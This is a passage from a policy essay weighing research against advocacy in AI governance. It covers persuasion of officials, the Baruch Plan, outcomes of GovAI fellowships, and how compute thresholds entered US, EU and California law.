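Segerie breaks persuasion into four stages, numbered 0 to 3, which are unrelated to Green-Lowe's levels. An official at stage 0 knows that serious people think AI is a big problem. At stage 1, the official believes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. At stage 2, the official actively pushes for safety, and at stage 3 keeps pushing even when this requires sacrifices or nobody else will help.

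He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached stage 0. About 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He places roughly three of them at stage 3. He thinks the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and those around them matter most, and he estimates that most of this group have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

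That is hard to check. The national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology in 2026 were much more worried, but nearly all of them had already worked on AI policy, so both findings could be right.

One reader thought the stages were too uneven and proposed eight, which would, among other changes, separate private agreement from public statements. Segerie liked the change. A more serious problem is that officials can act without passing through the stages at all. Another reader, with some experience of Washington politics, couldn't name anyone who had won over a political operator by describing rogue superintelligence, but had succeeded by describing a terrorist cell that uses AI to make a virus. An official worried about such an attack might vote for mandatory testing, which could also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, without ever believing in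 that risk.

To get evidence beyond his own meetings, Segerie and his colleagues searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 (about 34%). Only 32 discussed biological risks. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" each appeared in 15, and "takeover" appeared in one. He took this to mean that almost nobody in the consultation was talking about existential risk.

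A reader then had an AI model check every submission for the idea rather than the word, and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute. Segerie accepted that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but replied that fearing loss of control is not the same as fearing extinction. He used another model to review 64 submissions that his own tool had flagged, and found that about nine, or 0.6% of all submissions, described the risk as existential.

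Nine is probably a low count, because the reader's search had turned up at least 44 submissions outside his 64. The more important limitation is that the submissions show only what organisations chose to write. Segerie himself describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten civil society groups, most of which had signed the red lines call. It named no risk because the groups feared that officials would stop reading. A word search therefore can't distinguish a shortage of persuaded people from a shortage of people willing to speak.

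His figures on access come from *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society, and one with academics or research institutes. Google had ten. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI that year up to mid-October, two-thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society.

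This is good evidence that companies had far more access than anyone else while the EU was finishing its AI Act. It is weaker evidence about the balance between research and advocacy, because the twelve civil society meetings were not necessarily about catastrophic risk, and companies bring more than persuasive staff. Corporate Europe Observatory also published a 134-page document that Meta sent to national governments. The document set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council in three columns, and a fourth column gave Meta's preferred wording for dozens of provisions, with reasons. The advocates lacked, among other things, somebody to write a document like that.

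### The research Segerie still wants

Segerie does not want research to stop, and he changed his title from "Political Will, Not Research" because some studies bear directly on the problem. He first lists research into what convinces people. He cites a study of deep canvassing, in which campaigners' ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He infers that a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff will achieve almost nothing, so officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. He therefore argues that funders should stop treating a second organisation with the same message as redundant.

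The study could also make a funder less keen on advocacy, because each meeting has a small effect and many are needed. Segerie's most encouraging case is Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together a cross-party group of MPs who signed a statement on superintelligence. Parliamentary hearings followed. CAIP's meetings led to accepted edits but no law.

Advocates may waste much of their effort if they choose the wrong message. A professional advocate who commented on the essay described a Social Change Lab trial with about 3,500 participants that tested how messages about eleven possible harms from AI affected people's willingness to act. Job losses were the harm people raised first when unprompted, but they were among the least effective at getting people to act. Reading about AI in warfare increased concern about extinction more than reading about extinction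 did. An advocate would be unlikely to guess either result.

The rest of Segerie's list includes:

- methods for turning broad support into specific requirements for AI companies
- measures of how political will is changing
- experiments that show AI models behaving dangerously, which he uses in his presentations to policymakers
- a shared library of safety techniques that smaller companies could adopt cheaply
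- studies that might prove his strategy wrong

This programme is substantial, so his position is more a preference for research that advocates and regulators can use soon than a preference for advocacy over research.

### When the field did not know what to ask for

The case that knowledge was the scarce resource was much stronger a few years earlier. Luke Muehlhauser then led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported spending hundreds of hours discussing possible policy goals with experienced colleagues. They had very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm, and didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

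In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser called this problem "sign uncertainty" because nobody knows whether a policy's effect is positive or negative. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards.

In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so on average it produces 40 units at $25,000 each. If the grant instead had a 30% chance of achieving nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average would fall to 10 units at $100,000 each. A funder could reasonably refuse the second grant even though its chance of success is still 40%.

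Even where knowledge is scarce, funding more research may not produce much of it. Muehlhauser warned that several people, including himself, had spent years trying to clarify which goals were worth pursuing, without obviously making much progress. Agreement on those goals may even have declined.

Open Philanthropy then commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 people in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses. Among other things, it asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. ChatGPT came out soon afterwards, and someone who had worked on the survey later warned that the report might seem to have odd omissions, because events had opened policy windows that the respondents could not have considered.

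By April 2023 Muehlhauser was willing to suggest specific policies. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) included export controls on the most capable models, security features on advanced chips, and licences for large computing clusters and frontier AI development. His other ideas included independent testing, incident reports, clearer liability, and a way to shut down large training runs quickly. He noted that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

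He cautioned that none of the ideas on the list had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might turn out to do harm, and that, as far as he knew, none was detailed enough to implement immediately. His own view of one policy had already changed. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research, but he now weakly expected them to do harm, partly because they might bring dangerous AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind again. By his later view, an advocate who had spent that year lobbying for the subsidies would have been making things worse.

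Green-Lowe thinks this caution is out of date. He argued in 2025 that deep uncertainty is reasonable only in a field's early years, and that anyone who still doubts AI safety rules should name a specific cost that might outweigh the benefits. He estimated that CAIP's model bill would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If the bill had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life were worth a conservative $1 million, the expected benefit would be $1 trillion.

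The calculation is correct if the bill can only help. If the bill also had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster of the same size, for instance by giving a more reckless developer the lead, the expected benefit would be zero. Green-Lowe argues that companies are very unlikely to move abroad to avoid moderate rules, and this argument supports his case more than the trillion-dollar figure does.

He is fairly convincing about modest requirements such as audits and whistleblower protection, but bigger choices remain difficult. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the organisation behind *AI 2027*, Marsh still called near-term AI policy confusing, apart from two recommendations. Marsh found that some proposals look great until somebody traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

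### Whether more advocacy could do harm

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, worries that early laws will lock in the wrong rules. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that regulation creates path dependency, and gave the example of AI models that anyone can download and modify. He said these models might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, in which case rules discouraging such models would be a serious mistake. He also admitted that the models might turn out terribly.

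Ball made a similar point about AI that keeps learning after its release. If developers do this by giving a model a much larger working memory, regulators may not have to change much. But if the model rewrites itself as it goes, a test before release will show much less about how it behaves later. He doesn't want lawmakers to assume either outcome.

Segerie replies that the disagreement is mostly about the size of the risk. If the chance of a takeover is about 50%, he thinks doing nothing is far more dangerous than a bad rule. But when the risk is high, a rule that increases it is also more dangerous, so his reply works only for measures that he already has good reason to think will help. Green-Lowe gives a better answer. AI is changing faster each year, he points out, so lawmakers who wait for it to settle down will probably find the job harder.

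Ball is also a counterexample to the idea that opponents simply haven't had the conversation. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, but thought a model was unlikely to turn against people. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and supported its milder successor, SB 53, the next year. When 80,000 Hours asked why, he mentioned changes in the bill and better mutual understanding with AI safety advocates. But the main new fact was OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which convinced him that AI would soon become much more capable. Both evidence and discussion seem to have contributed to his change of position.

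The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries instead about "pessimization", his term for the way people who campaign for a goal can help bring about its opposite. This happens most easily when they raise the alarm without saying what anyone should do. In his view, early warnings about AGI offered few practical ways to reduce the danger, and much of the attention they drew went into founding the companies now racing to build AGI.

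*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that the concept explains little and that we should instead look for the ordinary causes of each failure. That seems right, but the cause Ngo identifies is fairly ordinary, since people who believe a technology will be enormously powerful may want to build it first.

Segerie partly agrees but answers that advocates now have plenty of concrete requests, such as enforcement of the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. This is in some tension with his advice elsewhere in the essay to lean towards explaining one's whole view of the risks, because a recommendation without its reasons is brittle. He also reports that after Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI-assisted hacking, Europe pushed hard for technological sovereignty, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. Ngo would have predicted something close to this, since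 an official who has just learned how powerful AI is may well decide that the country needs its own.

An organisation that advocates openly can also lose its access to policymakers. Segerie accepts this objection, because international institutions invite CeSIA partly as a serious technical organisation, and he thinks pure advocacy groups eventually reach a limit to their influence. He answers that some groups can speak bluntly while others work quietly inside institutions. He also thinks that speaking frankly is less risky than it used to be, now that AI companies discuss the dangers in public.

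Green-Lowe goes further, arguing that discretion fails either way. If a safety organisation passes as a general national security think tank, politicians have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency. If it fails, they can see that it is hiding something. But a general think tank may get a meeting that CAIP would not, and that meeting has some value even if nobody calls later. CeSIA had removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional. Segerie now regrets this, but when a reader urged him to put extinction risk back on the site, he replied that it wasn't a priority and that the website is mostly there to open doors.

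Nobody in this debate has measured how much access to policymakers organisations lose by being candid. The loss probably differs between a campaign group that has never been invited to the Commission and a research institute that helps write the Commission's technical guidance.

### Why the ratio cannot settle it

The ratio of 3.6 to 1 describes how many people already do each job, but a funder needs to know what the next person would add. If a field has finished bills that nobody has time to take to Congress, the funder should hire an advocate. But a field with the same ratio might instead have congressional staff asking advocates for details that nobody has worked out, and then the funder should hire a researcher. Green-Lowe's multiplier argument requires an estimate of how much a researcher helps each advocate, which a headcount doesn't provide.

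That figure depends heavily on how sure the advocates are that their policies help. Suppose a policy would do 100 units of good with probability q, and 100 units of harm otherwise. If advocates get it passed without knowing whether it will help or harm, the average result is 100 × (2q − 1) units of good. If they could find out beforehand through research, they would drop the harmful policies, and the average would be 100 × q.

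The research raises the average from 40 units to 70 (75%) when q is 0.7, but only from 90 to 95 (less than 6%) when q is 0.95. For Green-Lowe's 56 or so advocates, the first improvement is worth about 42 extra advocates and the second about three, although the number of staff is the same in both cases. This is the most favourable case for research, because it assumes a clear answer, and Muehlhauser had found that research often didn't give one.

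Segerie would like one advocate for every researcher, or perhaps even three. With Green-Lowe's total of about 258 people, a 1 to 1 ratio would mean moving about 73 researchers into advocacy, and a 3 to 1 ratio about 138. It may well be right to move the first ten but not the last fifty, since each move leaves more advocates who need material and fewer researchers to produce it. Some researchers would also be bad at advocacy, as Green-Lowe more or less concedes when he says that the best advocates are typically extroverts.

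The experience of people who try to do more would be better evidence. Segerie says colleagues often told him somebody was already covering an institution, and he then found that one person had given one talk there in 2023. To his knowledge, CeSIA was the first organisation to present privately on loss of control at three major international institutions. He won't name them publicly, but if he is right, this is a much better argument for another advocate than any headcount. But another lobbyist would not have helped CAIP decide on its insurance minimum.

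Sometimes the same people do the research and help turn it into policy. Muehlhauser describes how two American foundations paid for research on the danger that the collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. Shortly before the report came out in 1991, Ash Carter and his co-authors presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said that it had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. Carter, who would have counted as a researcher by job title, then helped to draft the law that became the Nunn-Lugar programme, which had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013. Some political will already existed, because the senators and their staff were working on a similar scheme, but Carter still needed a meeting with them, which the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged.

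## The reply that foundational research prepares people and ideas

Ash Carter was able to help draft the Nunn-Lugar law because he had already studied the problem when the senators needed someone who understood it. In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe argues that AI governance research is valuable mainly because it prepares people in this way.

He starts from the important decisions that a head of state, general, diplomat, company executive or AI researcher will someday make. Earlier research can supply "assets" that help them choose well. These can be technical solutions or strategic insights, but also a shared sense of the risks or a competent adviser whom the decision-maker trusts.

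Dafoe contrasts two views of which assets are worth funding. On the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. This model suits problems where everyone knows what the result should be, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. He thinks researchers help keep it popular because funders like a concrete story about what a grant will produce, and academic careers depend on publications.

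On the field-building model, most of the value lies in what the work does for researchers and their field. Dafoe lists five assets of this kind:

- experts from many disciplines turn their attention to AI governance
- researchers become more competent as a by-product of their projects
- people with thoughtful views on long-term risks gain authority and prestige
- the field grows, with wider networks and more room for junior staff
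- institutions screen junior researchers, train them, give them credentials and place them in jobs

He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the written product. He thought the written product accounted for more of the value in technical AI safety, though still less than half. He didn't explain how he reached either number, so they are best read as the guesses of someone whose own institute trained researchers.

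The 80% is also only a share, so the total could still be small. Green-Lowe's multiplier argument uses invented figures in which a theorist's papers add 0.006 units of progress a year and an advocate adds 1. If the papers were only a fifth of the theorist's value, the total would be 0.03 units, and one advocate would still be worth about 33 theorists. Dafoe's model can reverse that result only if some researchers go on to do something far more valuable than their papers.

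He still thinks it may be best to emphasise good papers. He compares AI governance to basic science, where governments award grants mainly on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the expertise, networks and new businesses it produces. These by-products presumably depend on the quality of the work, since someone who writes careless papers about chip exports learns little about chips and would be a poor adviser to ministers.

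He preferred people over plans because he was uncertain about the problem. AI might produce one system far more capable than any human, an "ecology" of many systems, or a general-purpose technology that changes society as electricity did. If the first is likely and close, researchers should concentrate on the few groups that might build such a system. The other two would require experts on many more subjects, from nuclear deterrence to labour markets.

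For the same reason, Dafoe predicts that any plan for the international control of AI written many years ahead is "almost guaranteed to fail". Its author would have to guess which governments matter, what the danger is and which inputs anyone can control. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile. He says he has learned a great deal about the problem that is hard to write down but that he could use when a particular situation arose. That may well be true, but a funder can't easily check it.

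### The attempt to control atomic energy

Dafoe's main example is the effort to put nuclear technology under international control after the Second World War. The novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and Dafoe credits him with helping the physicist Leo Szilard see the need for global control. But Wells could not have known how the Soviet Union and the United States would bargain over Eastern Europe, or who would be US president.

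Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) tell the story in much more detail in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In July 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr sent President Roosevelt a memorandum proposing international control, without saying how it would operate. Two months later Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, suggested sharing scientific information and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. In November 1945 Bush added a sequence of stages that would end with the United States giving up its bombs.

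According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 reflected Bush and Conant's basic philosophy, and it became the basis of the official American proposal. But its central mechanism was different from theirs. The report concluded that inspections would not be enough and proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous facility itself.

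The Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) is dated less than ten weeks after the Secretary of State set up the responsible committee on 7 January. In the foreword, he relayed the consultants' own view that the report was "a place to begin, a foundation on which to build".

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, taught the other consultants how atomic energy worked and then drafted most of the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think nobody could have written it without a scientist. This is good evidence that an expert who can improvise is valuable.

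Oppenheimer also made a serious mistake while improvising. The plan relied heavily on "denaturing", adding another isotope to nuclear fuel so that it could run a power station but not easily make a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after the report became public, and it has not worked out. Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have foreseen this. A few months of published criticism, the process Kingdon called softening, might have exposed the error, so Oppenheimer would have benefited from having more written work to draw on.

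Much of what happened next depended on individuals. General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, used his control of secret information to persuade President Truman that the American monopoly would last. He also tried to replace the consultants with his own advisers.

On 17 March 1946, the day the committee sent its report to the Secretary of State, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to lead the negotiations at the United Nations, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He added punishments that the Soviet Union could not veto, gave mining back to private companies and asked for a survey of Soviet resources as the first step.

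The scientists disliked the appointment but could not respond effectively, because none of them belonged to Truman's inner circle. Oppenheimer had made such a bad impression at a meeting in October 1945 that Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". In December 1946 the Soviet Union and Poland abstained on the plan, which amounted to a veto.

### Whether the failure helps Dafoe's case

The failure fits his prediction about plans. If a proposal experts wrote three months before the negotiations could not survive them, one written ten years earlier would probably have done worse.

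But the experts did not save the negotiations either. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to him like a threat to his state's survival. They conclude that better-informed policymaking probably wouldn't have produced an agreement, which would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945 or military equality between the two countries. Since no kind of preparation was likely to succeed, the case cannot show that preparing people works better than preparing plans.

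The atomic bomb is also an unfair test of advance planning, because very little planning took place. The bomb was secret until August 1945, so most experts could not study how to govern it, and the few officials who knew were busy with the war. Researchers, by contrast, have been able to discuss AI governance openly for years.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single observation and recommend learning from particular moments instead of the outcome. Some of those moments support the critics' case against research. They conclude that technical experts may contribute most by shaping political discussions, "rather than marginally more scientific or academic work". Green-Lowe says something similar about AI. But they also quote the historian Barton Bernstein's finding that scientists in 1946 put far more energy into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into analysing the American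 plans for international control. Their campaign left less time for the kind of criticism the plan needed.

The work on the Baruch Plan still had some use, though much less than its drafters had hoped. A much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later issued a study, *The Baruch Plan*, as the United States prepared for a second round of talks on strategic weapons. The study's foreword recommends the reasons for the plan's failure as a useful lesson.

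### Ideas in stock and people in stock

Defenders of foundational research often merge two claims. The first is that research produces ideas that officials can use later, when a policy window opens. The second is that it prepares people who can work out what to do when a window opens on an issue nobody planned for.

The two claims are in tension. If plans written years ahead almost always fail, a stock of finished plans is worth little, and Dafoe's essay mainly defends research as a way to prepare people. Kingdon's account gives more support to preparing ideas. The tension is smaller if an idea can be one part of a plan. For example, later proposals for atomic control kept the stages from Bush's plan, though not the plan as a whole.

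The claim about ideas is easier to test than the claim about people, because ideas leave traces in documents. It would gain support if a law contained a provision that researchers had published before the window opened, the drafters said they took it from that work, and nobody else was likely to have suggested it. It would lose support if the drafters got the provision from a company, invented it themselves, or ignored a well-developed proposal on exactly their subject. Citations alone prove little. For example, GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* notes that expert testimony to the House and Senate cited its paper on regulating frontier AI, but this shows only that the witnesses knew the paper. Compute thresholds are a better test, because a number in a law can be compared with the numbers in earlier research.

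To confirm that foundational research prepares people, someone would have to show that former researchers in government handled an unexpected problem better than the people who would otherwise have held their jobs. The claim would be weaker if former researchers rarely took part in decisions, if offices without them decided just as well, or if the same people would have reached the same posts without doing the research.

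A defender who doesn't separate the claim about people from the claim about ideas is hard to prove wrong. The defender can point to the stock of ideas if an idea from a paper turns up in a law, and to what the researchers learned if it doesn't.

### Where the researchers went

Most of the available evidence about people concerns the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded. Its best-known alumna in government is Jade Leung, who helped found and lead it and then worked for OpenAI. According to GovAI, she is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute and adviser on AI to the Prime Minister.

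Her colleagues, however, came from many places. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute as staffed by people from OpenAI and Google and becoming a model for other countries. According to a UK government report, its early research leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford. The British government could evidently find expert staff outside governance institutes, though it might still have needed someone like Leung to connect technical work to policy.

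GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that about 60% of alumni of its three-month fellowships had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest were in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields. Recent fellows and visiting scholars had gone to the US Senate, the AI Security Institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. GovAI also lent staff to the British government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and its policy director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

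The 60% figure is much better evidence than a list of famous alumni, because it accounts for people whose careers went elsewhere. But it combines jobs in government with jobs at think tanks and AI companies, and GovAI does not say how many fall into each group.

The figure also doesn't show what the fellowships caused. The only attempt to estimate this seems to be a survey in GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The average respondent thought the fellowship had brought their career forward by one year and increased their future impact by 50%. People are poor judges of what would have happened otherwise, and those who enjoyed the programme may have been more likely to reply. Even if accurate, the one-year estimate suggests that the typical fellow would have reached the same point a year later. That year could matter a lot if the important decisions come soon, but this is a more modest claim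 than saying that research created these experts.

Selection makes the problem worse. GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and took on 74 or 81 fellows (its own figures differ). Fewer than one applicant in 200 got a place, and those who did would probably have done well without the fellowship.

The large number of rejections makes a better study possible. GovAI could follow the applicants it came closest to accepting and see how many work in AI governance a year later. If 50% did, compared with 60% of fellows, a cohort of 81 would have produced about eight additional people in the field. If only 20% did, it would have produced about 32. GovAI has recently built a database of its alumni's careers, but it would also need to track the people it turned down.

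Other programmes show why simple counts can mislead. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* includes a senior fellow who already worked on national security policy at the AI Security Institute and had held senior posts elsewhere in the British government. A count of "fellows in government" would include him, although the fellowship did not put him there. Two programmes can also reasonably count the same person as a success. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* features a former fellow who went on to GovAI, where she led work on an international report on AI safety, and now works at Microsoft.

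### How far the reply goes

If most of a paper's value lies outside the written product, any paper can seem worthwhile, because its defenders can reply that even if nobody used it, its author learned something. Dafoe's model rules out careless work, which produces neither expertise nor authority. It is less useful for choosing between two careful papers, one on a question nobody will ever face and one on a problem officials have now. Both may train their authors in some sense, but the second teaches more about how government works and might also be used.

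Successes are also easy to pick out afterwards. Carter and Leung are remembered because they ended up close to power, but nobody writes about the researcher who spent five years on international control, never met a minister and left the field. A fair assessment would count everyone who started in foundational research, including those who left.

Research is also not the only way to train people. CAIP's staff learned a lot about federal agencies by drafting a bill. People who spend a year in a ministry learn how decisions get made and meet the people who make them. Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* lists scholarships, career advice and professional networks as kinds of field-building, and a funder can pay for all of these directly. GovAI itself now runs an "Applied Track" for fellows who work on projects other than research, which it introduced because of growing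 demand for people in operations, communications and policy engagement.

Research may still be the best training for some roles. Both companies and campaigners have to trust a vice-chair of the EU's code of practice, for example, and a record of careful published work helps to earn that trust. An advocate would find it harder to earn. This justifies some research, but it doesn't show that the field needs more than three researchers for every advocate.

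Many people trained through research go to AI companies. Dafoe left GovAI for Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had already been advising two of the company's founders informally, and that from inside he could do more because he would understand the company's decisions better and reach more of the people making them. This is a success on his model, because the decision-makers he had in mind from the beginning included company executives.

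The reply that foundational research prepares people is a weaker answer to the complaint that research does little for policymakers when those people join AI companies. A former researcher who now works at Google can still brief officials, but those officials may have to regulate Google. They can allow for the researcher's bias, as they do with lobbyists, but they have also lost a potential recruit. People also move in the other direction, as Leung did when she left OpenAI for the British government, so a count of where people work one year after a fellowship could mislead either way.

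Dafoe accepted in a footnote that the product model becomes more appropriate as problems come into focus, become urgent and need a written solution. This qualification is more important now than when he wrote it. His extreme example is drafting a constitution for an important new institution, and even there he expects the experts' unwritten knowledge to be critical.

Several problems in AI governance have since moved in that direction. GovAI expected much of its 2026 work on risk management to cover how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. Its director also reported that companies and government bodies were requesting expert advice more often. By Dafoe's reasoning, the written product should now account for more than the 20% he gave it in 2020.

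## Compute thresholds as a test of the reply

Compute thresholds are the defenders' best example of research that ended up in law. They apply duties only to AI models trained with more than a stated amount of computation. Researchers had measured that computation for years before any government used it to decide which models to regulate. Since 2023, the United States, the European Union, California and New York have all adopted such thresholds. This order of events fits the claim that research prepares ideas for later use, but it is harder to establish that the research caused the rules, and the rules could still be bad.

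### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token. The physicist Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, used this estimate with colleagues in a 2020 paper on how language models improve with size, data and compute.

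Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations is at 3.6 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but about a third of the 10^26 threshold used in the United States. The case is realistic, since Meta reported in 2024 that its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. European law presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, while California's law does not cover it.

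Outsiders who don't know the number of parameters or tokens can estimate compute from the hardware instead. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 65 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The total is again about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Companies usually keep these figures secret too, so outside estimates can be badly wrong.

The formula also leaves out some of the computation. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so a developer has to count both the generation and the learning. A law needs to say whether it counts this computation. California's does, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, which quotes a definition covering the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material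 modification.

### From measurement to a clause in a law

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, the source of the three-and-a-half-month doubling time that Dafoe cited in his agenda a few months later. That year, Tim Hwang argued in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people who studied AI's effects on society had neglected hardware. In 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors recommended that an AI lab measure in great detail the computing power used in one project, to see whether others could do the same.

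Better measurements followed in 2022, when Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim and colleagues compiled data on important AI systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Officials could therefore consult published estimates of the size of a training run. Shavit's 2023 paper then described how inspectors might check what a company had used its chips for. None of this work yet proposed writing a compute threshold into law.

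*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, was much closer to one. Its authors, led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, recommended safety standards for the most capable models and ways for regulators to see what developers were doing and make them comply. Because nobody can measure a model's dangerous abilities before it exists, an appendix on legal definitions discussed training compute as a practical stand-in. This is the GovAI paper that witnesses cited in Congress.

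President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share their plans, security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The Commerce Department could change both numbers.

The order cites no research and doesn't explain why it uses 10^26. The better evidence of influence concerns the people involved, though it doesn't show who chose the number. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had played a key role in drafting the order, citing a researcher who knew about the drafting and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Buchanan, then the White House's special adviser on AI, had explained AI to national security officials in *The AI Triad* (2020) as a combination of algorithms, data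 and computing power. So at least one senior official had arrived with the idea that a government could act on computing power.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have made the reports routine.

The European Parliament's June 2023 position on the AI Act contained no compute threshold. One appeared during the negotiations that autumn, and the final agreement came less than six weeks after Biden's order. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have the capabilities that make it a systemic risk. The Commission explained that the number captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. This official account of how negotiators justified the number gives a practical reason and credits no research. The American order may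 have influenced the negotiators, but the timing alone can't show that, and they settled on a different number.

The influence of Biden's order on later American bills is better documented. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the order inspired the high training thresholds in those bills. The first important one was California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Its final version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a state agency could have set a new threshold for fine-tuned versions of those models, but only if they cost over $10 million.

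In California, the outside groups that promote a bill are called its sponsors, and one of this bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The Center's researchers wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which Green-Lowe used as an example of theorising. The same organisation therefore did work he puts at level 4 and, about a year later, work he puts at level 1, though it would be a stretch to say the paper led to the bill.

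Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous. A July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly quotes his demand that any framework "keep pace with the technology itself". After the veto, he set up a working group of researchers, which published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. One of the lead writers was Rishi Bommasani, whose call for evidence-based policy had prompted the reply from Casper and colleagues.

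With Wiener's next bill, SB 53, officials openly acknowledged the research. The committee analysis says the bill tries to implement the group's recommendations. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* says the bill's new provisions draw on them, and the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says the law built on them.

This is about as good as evidence from officials' accounts gets, though both officials had a reason to credit the report generously. Newsom had just vetoed a popular bill, and Wiener wanted his signature on another one. A report by eminent scientists made it easier for them to agree, which is close to what Weiss called political use. The report also came too late to be the source of the 10^26 compute threshold, which was already in Biden's order and SB 1047. The officials' accounts are better evidence that the report influenced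 the rest of the law, especially the decision to require disclosure instead of particular safety measures.

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor then negotiated amendments. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois. By then, governments had been carrying the threshold from one text to the next for two years.

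| Measure | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | More than 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate other models | In force |
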